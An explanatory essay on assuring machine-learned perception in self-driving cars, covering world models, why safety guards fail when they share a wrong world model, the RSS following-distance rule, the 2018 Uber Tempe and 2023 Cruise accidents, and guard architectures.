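# Assuring the accuracy of machine-learned perception in autonomous systems

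## What a perception subsystem does and what it produces

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal that people have set. The usual example is a self-driving car driving to an address; others are unmanned aircraft and mobile robots. Engineers generally divide its functions into perception and action. Perception turns sensor data into a continually updated representation of the surroundings, called the world model. Action uses the world model to plan the next movements and carries them out.

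Assurance is the work of giving good reasons to believe that a system will cause harm very rarely or never. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides this work into showing that the world model stays accurate as the world changes and showing that the actions are safe if the model is right. Conventional software can usually handle the actions. For example, given a car's speed and the state of the road, it can calculate whether the car can stop within forty metres. Showing that the model is right is much harder, because the perception subsystem that builds it usually relies on machine learning, in which software takes its behaviour from examples instead of written rules.

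### Why the machine needs a model

A car approaching a pedestrian must respond to where she will be in two seconds, which no sensor measures, so it needs a way to predict her position. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that anything that interacts effectively with part of the world must have a model of that part, a kind of simulation for predicting what will happen and choosing what to do.

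The principle comes from a theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 as "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System". The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a modern version, in which one can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model of its environment, though an interpretation with a simpler model may make more sense.

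Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get a firmer result from a stronger assumption. They consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and whose chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ. From that agent's choices alone, one can recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error no larger than

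$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, so an agent that is competent over long sequences must contain an accurate predictive model, though not necessarily an accurate model of rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.07 for an event with a probability of one half and about 0.0014 for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second bound is fourteen times the probability itself, so a competent agent may still have a badly wrong estimate of a rare event. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about these probabilities can be inferred from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results. Rodney Brooks's older view, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation, therefore remains tenable at least for machines that only react. The proofs assume a finite,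 fully observed environment whose rules never change, whereas a car's sensors register only part of a street.

The practical case for a model in a self-driving car rests on plainer grounds. Designers of classical controllers use a model at the design stage and leave it out of the finished machine. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, notes that this stops working when conditions change during operation, as air pressure and temperature do when an aircraft climbs. A street changes from one second to the next, so the car has to build its model as it drives. There is also the matter of checking. People state safety requirements in everyday terms, such as not hitting pedestrians, and software can check a plan against that requirement only if the model contains pedestrians. (Some newer systems go straight from sensor data to a planned path without an explicit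 world model.)

### One pedestrian, from the sensors to the world model

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had computed about her in the preceding seconds. The software is long out of date, and Bloomfield and Rushby call its way of combining sensors particularly poor, but the steps it followed are still standard.

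Perception starts with sensors, and the car had three kinds. A lidar on the roof measured distance by timing the return of laser light, with a range of over 100 metres in all directions. Eight radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wide one reaching 65 metres. Eleven cameras covered the full circle, and the forward camera was also used to read signs and traffic lights. The sensors complement each other because one can detect what another misses. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible on the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact.

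Localisation estimates where the car is. Uber's engineers had driven the route beforehand to record a detailed map of kerbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. During the drive, the software continually matched sensor data to that map, and an inertial sensor refined the estimate.

The rest of perception concerns other objects on the road. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software for self-driving cars, divides this work into detection, tracking and prediction. Detection finds an object in the sensor data, draws a box around it and assigns it a class, such as vehicle or pedestrian. Tracking matches the object to the one detected a tenth of a second earlier and derives its speed and heading from its successive positions. Tracking often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its motion and then corrects the prediction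 with the new measurement. Motion prediction extends the track into the future.

Sensor fusion combines information from different sensors, and designers place it at different stages of processing. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes late fusion, in which cameras, lidars and radars each produce their own detections and the software then merges them. The Uber software used a priority scheme that favoured certain sensors and recent observations.

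Unfortunately, the software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed, so the object counted as new and had no known motion. The software then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an object of class "other" would stay where it was. The NTSB's timeline of the woman's entry in the world model follows.

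| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
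| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

The software tracked the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact. It misclassified her throughout, and it predicted her path wrongly until it was too late to stop within the braking limits that Uber had set. Failures outside perception also led to the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

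### What the world model contains

A self-driving car's world model resembles an annotated map that the software redraws many times a second. Jha and colleagues list its usual parts. The object list gives the location, size, velocity, type and inferred intent of each thing nearby. An occupancy grid divides the ground, seen from above, into squares and gives the probability that each is occupied. The grid can register an obstruction even when it fits none of the system's object classes. Other parts represent the traffic lanes, the signs and the state of the signals. The designer decides whether these parts form one model or several coordinated ones.

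Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a heavily learned system that still represents objects explicitly. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a neural network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their attributes and "embeddings", which are strings of numbers whose meaning the network acquired in training. The embeddings carry more information between components. The objects and road layout stay explicit partly so that other software can check correctness and safety while the car drives. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the output as dozens of individual objects per scene, including vehicles, pedestrians, fire hydrants, traffic cones and the road surface.

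Bloomfield and Rushby call all of this the local model, the state of the immediate surroundings. They distinguish it from the domain model, which represents how things in those surroundings move and interact, including braking, momentum, tyre friction and human reaction times. The system applies the domain model to the local model to predict what comes next. Programmers may write the domain model by hand, or it may come from machine learning. Perception also uses the domain model. For example, the tracker in the racing pipeline has the dynamics of racing cars and the layout of the track built into it, which helps it locate an opponent whose detection arrives late.

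The Tempe record shows why the distinction is useful. Uber's design did not allow for jaywalking, so the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from the woman's observed velocity that she would cross, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The misclassification was an error in the local model and the omission of jaywalking was a gap in the domain model, and fixing only one might not have been enough.

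The world model need not match reality in every detail, so long as actions that are safe in the model are also safe in the world.

### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning is most firmly established in detection. The object detector is typically a convolutional neural network, a program with layers of simple computing units and a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers give it a vast number of images that people have labelled with their contents, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. Tracking works with or without machine learning. Stratil and colleagues report that learned methods now dominate motion prediction because hand-written motion models handle interactions between road users poorly.

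Programmers can specify how stopping distance depends on speed and friction, but nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. A pedestrian may be sitting on the kerb, carrying a ladder or standing half hidden behind a van. Jha and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the direction of cause and effect. The world causes the image, and many different arrangements of the world can cause the same image, so the software has to infer a cause that the image does not determine. Developers use labelled examples in place of the missing specification. A reviewer who wants to verify the detector therefore has to check it against a collection of cases rather than a complete statement of correct behaviour.

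The assurance problem stems from how the network behaves between and beyond its training examples. Jha and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describe training as extremely sophisticated curve fitting. The fitted curve passes close to the training examples and determines the network's answer for any new input. This works where the world varies as smoothly as the curve, but they observe that safety-critical systems often fail in unanticipated cases that differ abruptly from their neighbours. As evidence they cite adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer, often drastically. They think the usual concern about attackers misses the point that such images also show how close a wrong answer may lie to a correct one.

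An average conceals this. In an invented example, a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them pushing bicycles. A detector that misses all 20 and finds everyone else scores 99.8 per cent. Stratil and colleagues observe that existing systems perform well on benchmarks but show limited robustness in real use. Vehicles that rely on learned perception can still have good overall safety records. Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. But a good overall record is little guide to how a system will handle an input unlike those it has already met, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby there is no strong method for guaranteeing that a network which is right on its training examples will be right on all similar ones.

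### The other meaning of "world model"

In current machine-learning research, "world model" often means something else. Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that researchers use the term inconsistently. Traditionally, it refers to a learned simulator that predicts, step by step, what would follow from an action in a given situation, so that a machine can rehearse actions without performing them. People also use the term more loosely for any network whose internal numbers capture regularities of the world.

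The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February 2026, is a simulator. It generates artificial camera and lidar data of scenes that a fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and engineers use the data to test the driving software. Waymo also calls the foundation model behind its driving software a world model. A learned simulator is closest to a domain model, because it captures how scenes develop rather than what is around the car at this moment, which the local model holds. For assuring perception, the relevant meaning of "world model" is the engineering one, the local and domain models together.

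### Terms for errors and for arguments about them

Engineers score perception by comparing its output with ground truth, the real state of the surroundings. At 2.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, the ground truth was that a woman on foot was crossing from the left. A car has no access to ground truth while driving, and even in testing people approximate it, usually with labels that human annotators or other software attach to recorded data.

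A misperception is any output that differs from ground truth. If a child steps out from behind a parked van and the perception subsystem reports nothing, that is a false negative. A false positive is a reported object or hazard that does not exist. False positives can trigger violent manoeuvres, which worried Uber's engineers enough that they had the software suppress emergency braking for one second while it verified the hazard. Whether the Tempe misperception counts as a false negative or a false positive depends on how outputs are scored. The software was right that something was there, but if outputs are scored by class, it missed a pedestrian and also reported a bicyclist who was not there.

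The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads, excluding highways, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, without heavy rain or accumulated snow. The software prevented anyone from engaging the system off the mapped routes, but the operator was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

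A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The top claim might be that a car will not hit pedestrians within its operational design domain. Narrower claims would support it, such as that perception reports pedestrians early enough and that the car brakes in time once they are reported, each backed by test results or analysis. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety-case approach.

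Engineers of dependable systems also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a design mistake or a broken component. It can produce an error, which is an incorrect value in the system's internal state. An error can in turn produce a failure, which is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. In Tempe, the rule that discarded tracking history was a fault, the entry "bicycle, stationary" was an error, and the failure occurred when the car drove on towards a person it should have stopped for. The failure of a component, such as an object detector, is also a fault in the car that contains it. Sometimes a system has time to detect and correct an error before it causes a failure, which engineers call fault tolerance.

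## Why a safety check fails when its world model is wrong

Engineers often make an autonomous system tolerate faults by adding a guard, a component that checks planned actions for safety and overrides any that fail. The planner may rely on machine learning, but the guard can be conventional software, because checking a plan is usually much easier than devising one. To check a proposed lane change, for example, a guard can project the paths of the car and its neighbours a few seconds ahead and calculate whether the car would come too close to any of them. Engineers can specify that calculation completely and verify it with established methods. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this arrangement.

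The guard takes the neighbours' positions and speeds from the world model. If the world model is wrong, the guard can calculate correctly and still approve an action that kills someone.

### The step that the guard cannot take

A safety argument that relies on a guard runs as follows:

1. The guard shows that the planned action is safe in the world model.
2. The world model is accurate in every respect that affects the safety of the action.
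3. The action is therefore safe in the world.

Write M for the world model, W for the world and a for an action. The guard establishes Safe(a, M), but the people on the street need Safe(a, W). The inference holds if

$$\text{Safe}(a, M) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(a, W) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Jha and colleagues call a model with this property "safely approximate". The property requires only that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in reality, so the model may still make a safe action look dangerous. If it places a pedestrian half a metre closer to the car than she is, the car brakes slightly early and nobody is hurt. If it places her half a metre too far away, the guard may approve a path that hits her.

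The guard's calculation is not evidence that the model is accurate, because all the guard's information about the pedestrian comes from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that runtime checks that work for actions may be impossible for perception because there is no independent knowledge of the world to check it against.

A contradiction in the world model shows that the model is wrong somewhere, so a guard could catch some errors by looking for contradictions. Uber's software in Tempe changed its classification of the same woman several times in about a second, and a simple test could have flagged that. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, for instance, its model shows an empty road, which contains no contradiction.

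The difficulty disappears when conventional engineering can supply the relevant part of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace. The guard needs only the aircraft's position, which a conventional navigation system provides. A car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and so far detecting them has required machine learning.

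### What a guard can conclude from its observations

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) proves a general result about this limit. The paper is about software agents, and its running example is one that helps a woman renew her passport, but its theorem assumes little about the setting.

Let R be a set of possible worlds. Each world w produces an observation obs(w), which is everything the guard can see. Let A(w) mean that the proposed action is acceptable in world w. A guard accepts or rejects the action on the basis of the observation alone, and it is sound if it never accepts an action in a world where the action is unacceptable. Alglave and Cousot show that the most permissive sound guard accepts an observation o exactly when

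$$A(w) \text{ holds for every } w \in R \text{ with } \text{obs}(w) = o$$

A guard bases its verdict on the observation, so it must give the same verdict in any two worlds that produce the same observation. If the action is acceptable in one world and unacceptable in the other, that verdict is wrong in one of them. The guard can therefore be right in every case only if no two worlds with the same observation need different verdicts.

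In the passport example, the woman edits her form after the agent has checked it, and nothing records the edit. The guard has the same observations whether or not she edited the form, so it must approve the submission in both cases or reject it in both. More computation on the same record cannot reveal the edit. The guard needs another observation, such as a fresh reading of the form.

In a car, the guard's observation is the world model. Suppose the model shows a clear lane for the next 60 metres. If perception sometimes misses pedestrians, the lane may be clear or may have a pedestrian in it, and the guard cannot tell which. Driving on is acceptable only if the lane is clear, so a sound guard would have to refuse. Because an undetected pedestrian is possible on almost any street, the car would hardly ever move.

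Actual guards let the car drive because their designers, in effect, leave the undetected pedestrian out of R. Alglave and Cousot state that their result holds only relative to the set of worlds the application supplies, and they prove that adding worlds can only remove acceptances. A designer who leaves out the undetected pedestrian is making a claim about perception, and evidence for that claim has to come from outside the guard, however well engineers have verified its code.

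The theorem requires a sound guard never to be wrong, whereas engineers accept a small probability of error. In practice, they need to know how likely it is that a pedestrian is in the lane when the model shows none. For example, if a pedestrian were in the lane at 1 check in 1,000, and perception missed 1 in 1,000 of those pedestrians, about one "clear lane" result in a million would be false. That rate may or may not be acceptable, but the guard cannot calculate either of the two input figures from its world model.

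### A following-distance rule and three wrong inputs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that the company Mobileye promotes for self-driving cars. Jha and colleagues describe its aim as ensuring that the car never causes an accident, whatever other vehicles do. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front.

The rule assumes that the front car may brake at its maximum rate at any moment. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates throughout that time at its maximum rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. With v_r for the speed of the rear car, v_f for the speed of the front car and b_max for the front car's hardest braking, the minimum distance is

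$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the result is negative, the rule requires no gap.

A rear car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s. At the minimum braking of 4 m/s², it then needs another 16²/8 = 32 metres to stop. If the car ahead is stationary, the required gap is therefore about 39.8 metres. If the car ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at the maximum of 8 m/s², it needs 15²/16 = 14.1 metres to stop, and the required gap falls to about 25.7 metres.

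Now suppose that a stationary car stands 30 metres ahead. The guard's verdict depends on what perception has put in the world model.

| Entry in the world model | Required gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car at 30 m (correct) | 39.8 m | Too close |
| Car at 30 m, moving at 15 m/s | 25.7 m | Pass |
| Stationary car at 45 m | 39.8 m | Pass |
| Stationary car at 20 m | 39.8 m | Too close |
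| No car | No calculation | Pass |

The entry that puts the car at 20 metres is wrong, but it doesn't harm this decision because it errs towards caution. The other three wrong entries let the rear car keep driving when it should be braking.

Even with the wrong speed, the guard intervenes after about 0.3 seconds, when the real gap, closing at 15 m/s, falls below 25.7 metres. If the rear car then reacts and brakes exactly as the rule assumes, it hits the stationary car at about 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it just in time, but the rule assumes only 4 m/s².

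Much smaller errors also change the required gap. If the car underestimates its own speed by 1 m/s, the guard requires a gap about 4.4 metres too short. Overestimating the front car's speed by the same amount, when its true speed is 14 m/s, makes the gap about 1.8 metres too short. The braking figures in the domain model can also be wrong. On an icy road where the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs almost 72 metres to be sure of stopping behind a stationary car, but a guard still set to 4 m/s² requires only 39.8 metres.

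A missing car is worse than any of these because the rule needs two cars to calculate anything. The guard makes no comparison, records no failed check, and produces the same output as on an empty road. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and two similar proposals, the "AI Safety Force Field" and REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. All three use the same local model as the planner, so they cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from it.

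### Tempe, 2018

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a safety check that changed the car's plan or started an emergency response if a detected object's predicted path crossed the car's own. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before.

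At 2.5 seconds before impact, the world model contained a bicycle predicted to continue along the lane to the car's left. That path did not cross the car's, so the software did not brake. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact, travelling at just under 20 m/s (45 mph). Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation with those limits, ignoring processing delay, gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The car could probably still have stopped if the model had contained a person crossing its path.

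A second later, the software had reclassified the object as "other" and recorded it as stationary and partly in the car's lane. The change of class erased the tracking history again, so the software had no record that the object was moving. It planned to steer around the object on the right, but the woman was walking from left to right, so the manoeuvre would have taken the car towards where she was heading. The plan was safe in the world model and remained valid for the next two data points.

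At 1.2 seconds before impact, the model placed a bicycle directly in the car's path. The class was still wrong, but the model now correctly showed that the car was about to hit something. The design of the response determined what happened next. Avoiding the collision required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, so the software suppressed braking for one second, during which the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake at the permitted maximum only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

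The SUV could have braked harder. Tempe police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. Full braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would at least have reduced the impact speed. The NTSB found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later changed the software to brake even when it cannot avoid a crash, and to keep an object's tracking history when the object's class changes.

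Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Giving a safety check its own sensors is one way to keep it from sharing the driving software's world model. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the result is probably optimistic.

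The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards the centre console. Her last long glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak oversight of its operators, insufficient state oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

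The crash shows that the hazard check gave no protection during the seconds when ordinary braking would have worked, but it does not show that the perception failure alone was enough to cause a death. Uber's own account supports this reading. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Methods of combining sensors have improved since then, though Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for their behaviour.

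### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured but survived.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the accident's technical causes for Cruise. The safety researcher Koopman (2024), who examined the accident using the published investigation, notes that Exponent's 86-page analysis is redacted, so outsiders cannot check every step.

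Perception worked well until the first impact. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the sensors detected the other car hitting her, and that the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Exponent concluded the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

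The world model went wrong after the taxi hit the woman. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop.

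Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response when another vehicle has scraped the side of the car. The software chose to do so because its world model misrepresented the collision. A safety check using the same model would have looked for obstacles on the route to the outermost lane and missed the woman, because the model did not contain her true location. An override is also an action, so its safety depends on the world model as much as the original plan's does. Designers often treat stopping or pulling over as a safe fallback, but here the car needed an accurate account of the collision to determine which of the two was safe.

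Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They expect training to cover other objects, such as traffic cones, and think the hard part is generalising from those objects to a person.

The other driver caused the first collision, and the perception errors explain the dragging. Cruise's dealings with regulators are a separate matter. Cruise says the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found no proof that staff meant to mislead anyone. However, ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise relied on a video to show officials the dragging and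 did not mention it aloud, even though transmission problems kept some of them from seeing it.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that after the incident Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its workforce. Bloomfield and Rushby think that Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed to the harsh reaction, so the severity of these consequences is a poor measure of how serious the perception errors were.

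### What such a guard is still worth

Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" is too strong if taken literally. Every world model contains some error, so the claim would imply that every guard that relies on a world model is worthless.

A guard still catches planning errors. Suppose that a planner proposes unsafe actions at a rate p because of its own mistakes, and at a rate q because of perception errors that the guard shares. If the guard catches a fraction c of the planning errors and none of the shared perception errors, the remaining rate is

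$$(1-c)\,p + q$$

In a hypothetical example, a car without a guard plans ten unsafe actions per million kilometres, nine because of planning errors and one because of perception errors. A guard that catches every planning error reduces the total from ten to one. If perception errors cause nine of the ten instead, the same guard reduces the total only to nine. No improvement to the guard can bring the total below the number caused by perception errors, so the guard's value depends on where the system's errors come from. A developer who has thoroughly verified the guard and wants a safer car has to work on perception next.

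A world model is rarely wrong about everything. If perception has missed a pedestrian on the left but correctly placed a lorry on the right, the safety check will still block a swerve into the lorry. Some checks are also insensitive to certain errors. The RSS distance rule uses position and speed, so mistaking a van for a lorry doesn't affect it if the position, speed and assumed braking stay the same. Uber's path prediction, by contrast, depended on the object's class.

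Designers can make a guard tolerate small errors by adding a margin. For example, adding five metres to every required gap covers errors of up to five metres in the estimated distance to the car ahead. This kind of margin does not help when a car is missing from the model, because the guard has no gap to check for that car.

A false positive can also make the guard dangerous, for example by causing it to brake hard on an open road with a lorry close behind. To avoid this, designers have to make the guard slower to act or have it ignore some of the hazards that perception reports. Uber chose a delay, and in Tempe, where the hazard was real, the delay used up most of the time left before the collision.

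## Choosing where the safety check gets its world model

A guard can get its world model in three ways. Conventional software can build a crude model from the guard's own sensors, but it recognises very little. The guard can share the planner's model, but then it has the same errors. A second learned perception subsystem can build a separate model, which may be right where the planner's is wrong, but it is very hard to show how often.

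Bloomfield and Rushby combine these options into eight architectures in the 2025 revision of their report. They treat a component as assured if conventional engineering gives strong grounds for relying on it, and as weakly assured if the main reason to rely on it is that several different components would have to fail together. They associate strong assurance with failure rates around 10⁻⁹, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and weak assurance with 10⁻³, though they call these figures speculative. In the table, a backup is a guard that relies entirely on conventional software for both sensing and action.

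| Architecture | Assured | Not assured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No guard | Nothing | Perception and actions | No protection from errors in either |
| 2. Conventional backup | The backup, for hazards it can detect | Perception and planning | Abrupt interventions and false alarms |
| 3. Guard on the shared world model | The guard's calculations | The world model, and therefore the guard's verdicts | More cautious driving, and no response to missing objects |
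| 4. Guard on the shared model, plus a backup | The backup | The world model | Abrupt interventions, but fewer |
| 5. Guard with its own learned world model | The guard's calculations | Both world models | False alarms when the models disagree |
| 6. Diverse perception subsystems feeding one guarded model | The whole system, weakly | Independence of the subsystems' failures | Errors in merging their outputs |
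| 7. Diverse perception feeding one guarded model, plus a backup | The backup and, weakly, the claim that it will rarely act | Independence of the subsystems' failures | Abrupt interventions, but rare |
| 8. The same, with a choice of backups for different conditions | The backups and the detector that selects one | Independence of the subsystems' failures | More components, and the risk of selecting the wrong backup |

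Without a guard, safety depends entirely on how well developers have trained and tested the learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider this credible assurance, though they say readers with more confidence in well-examined networks may read "unassured" as "somewhat assured".

### Machines that can do without learned perception

A conventional backup works best when the safety requirement concerns only the machine's own position. For example, if an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace starts to leave it, conventional guidance software can take over and steer it back. The learned software can then make any mistake inside the boundary without violating the requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many robots could have a similar "virtual cage". This argument holds only if there are no people inside the cage who could be hurt.

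Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles on a public street but does not need sophisticated learned perception on a dedicated, isolated track. The safety argument then depends on the bus's position and speed and on the barrier that keeps people off the track, all of which engineers can check by established methods. This approach requires building the track and confines the bus to it.

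A car in a city has no equivalent boundary, because the people it might hit are on the same streets and some step into its path.

### The limits of emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the nearest thing a city car has to a conventional backup. In its simplest form, a forward-looking radar measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead, and the car brakes if a collision is imminent. Jha and colleagues call this an independent guard because it uses its own sensors and its interventions depend little on the planner. They endorse independent guards for last-second protection and for checking that the car is still within its operational design domain. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-argument templates for a British defence laboratory, similarly divide the job among an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard.

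Emergency braking covers only some hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the American Automobile Association tested current systems and found that they gave some protection against running into the car ahead but none against side-on crashes at intersections. Manufacturers built those systems to a voluntary standard. A US rule, as it stood in mid-2025, sets a stricter one and will make emergency braking standard on all passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. But a better braking system still addresses mainly what is in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, but they doubt that human crashes are a good guide to how a self-driving car will fail. Some harms involve no collision. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency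 responders.

Braking hard is also a crude response, and the backup restricts how the car drives even when it never intervenes. Suppose the planner finds a gap in traffic and correctly calculates that it can merge safely. If the merge would bring the car close enough to another vehicle to trigger the backup, the planner has to give up the gap.

Other last-second functions can increase the danger. Jha and colleagues describe a planner that moves the car out of its lane to give a cyclist more room. A lane-keeping function acting as an independent guard detects only that the car is crossing a lane line, so it steers the car back towards the cyclist. The function works as designed but has no information about the reason for the manoeuvre.

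Bloomfield and Rushby also report a more favourable view of simple backups. A collision can have many causes, but in the last second the car can only brake or swerve, so a small suite of conventional functions might be enough. However, the suite would have to choose the right response every time, and to swerve safely it would need to know what is beside the car as well as ahead of it. Many of these functions in ordinary cars already use learned perception, and a backup built from those that do would lose the assurance that made a conventional backup attractive.

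### Guards that check the whole plan

An integrated guard checks the planned path several seconds ahead, so it can reject a dangerous plan before an emergency develops. To do that, it needs a world model almost as detailed as the planner's. Jha and colleagues find problems with building a separate model for the guard, whether with conventional or learned software. A conventional model would probably be less accurate than the planner's and cause false alarms. If it were just as accurate, the planner could use it too, and the car would not need learned perception. A learned model would need as much assurance as the planner's. It would also be expensive and would probably receive less development and testing, which would make it less trustworthy than the planner's.

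Jha and colleagues therefore prefer a guard that uses the planner's model, or a "shadow" model built from much the same sensors and software, which means the guard shares the planner's blind spots. They focus on keeping that model accurate.

Such a guard can still prevent many accidents. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a fallback layer that checks a learned planner's path and replaces it if it is faulty. In simulation the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent. It also made the car drive more conservatively, increasing passive behaviour by 29.5 per cent. The most common triggers included paths that left the drivable surface or ran into the predicted path of another road user. Those checks catch planning mistakes, so the 95 per cent reduction is weak evidence that the layer would prevent collisions with road users that perception has missed. A conventional backup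 covers some of those cases, and the guard reduces the number of emergencies that reach the backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider giving the guard a separate learned model, simpler than the planner's. The planner predicts where each object will go, so it has to distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle and may need to know which way a driver is looking. The guard could treat every object alike and surround it with a generous "safety box". A model without object classes would have avoided one of the faults in Tempe, where each change of class erased the pedestrian's tracking history. A simpler model seems likely to be more trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it would be hard to provide credible assurance for it. They rate this design no higher than a guard that shares the planner's model, unless something compares the two models.

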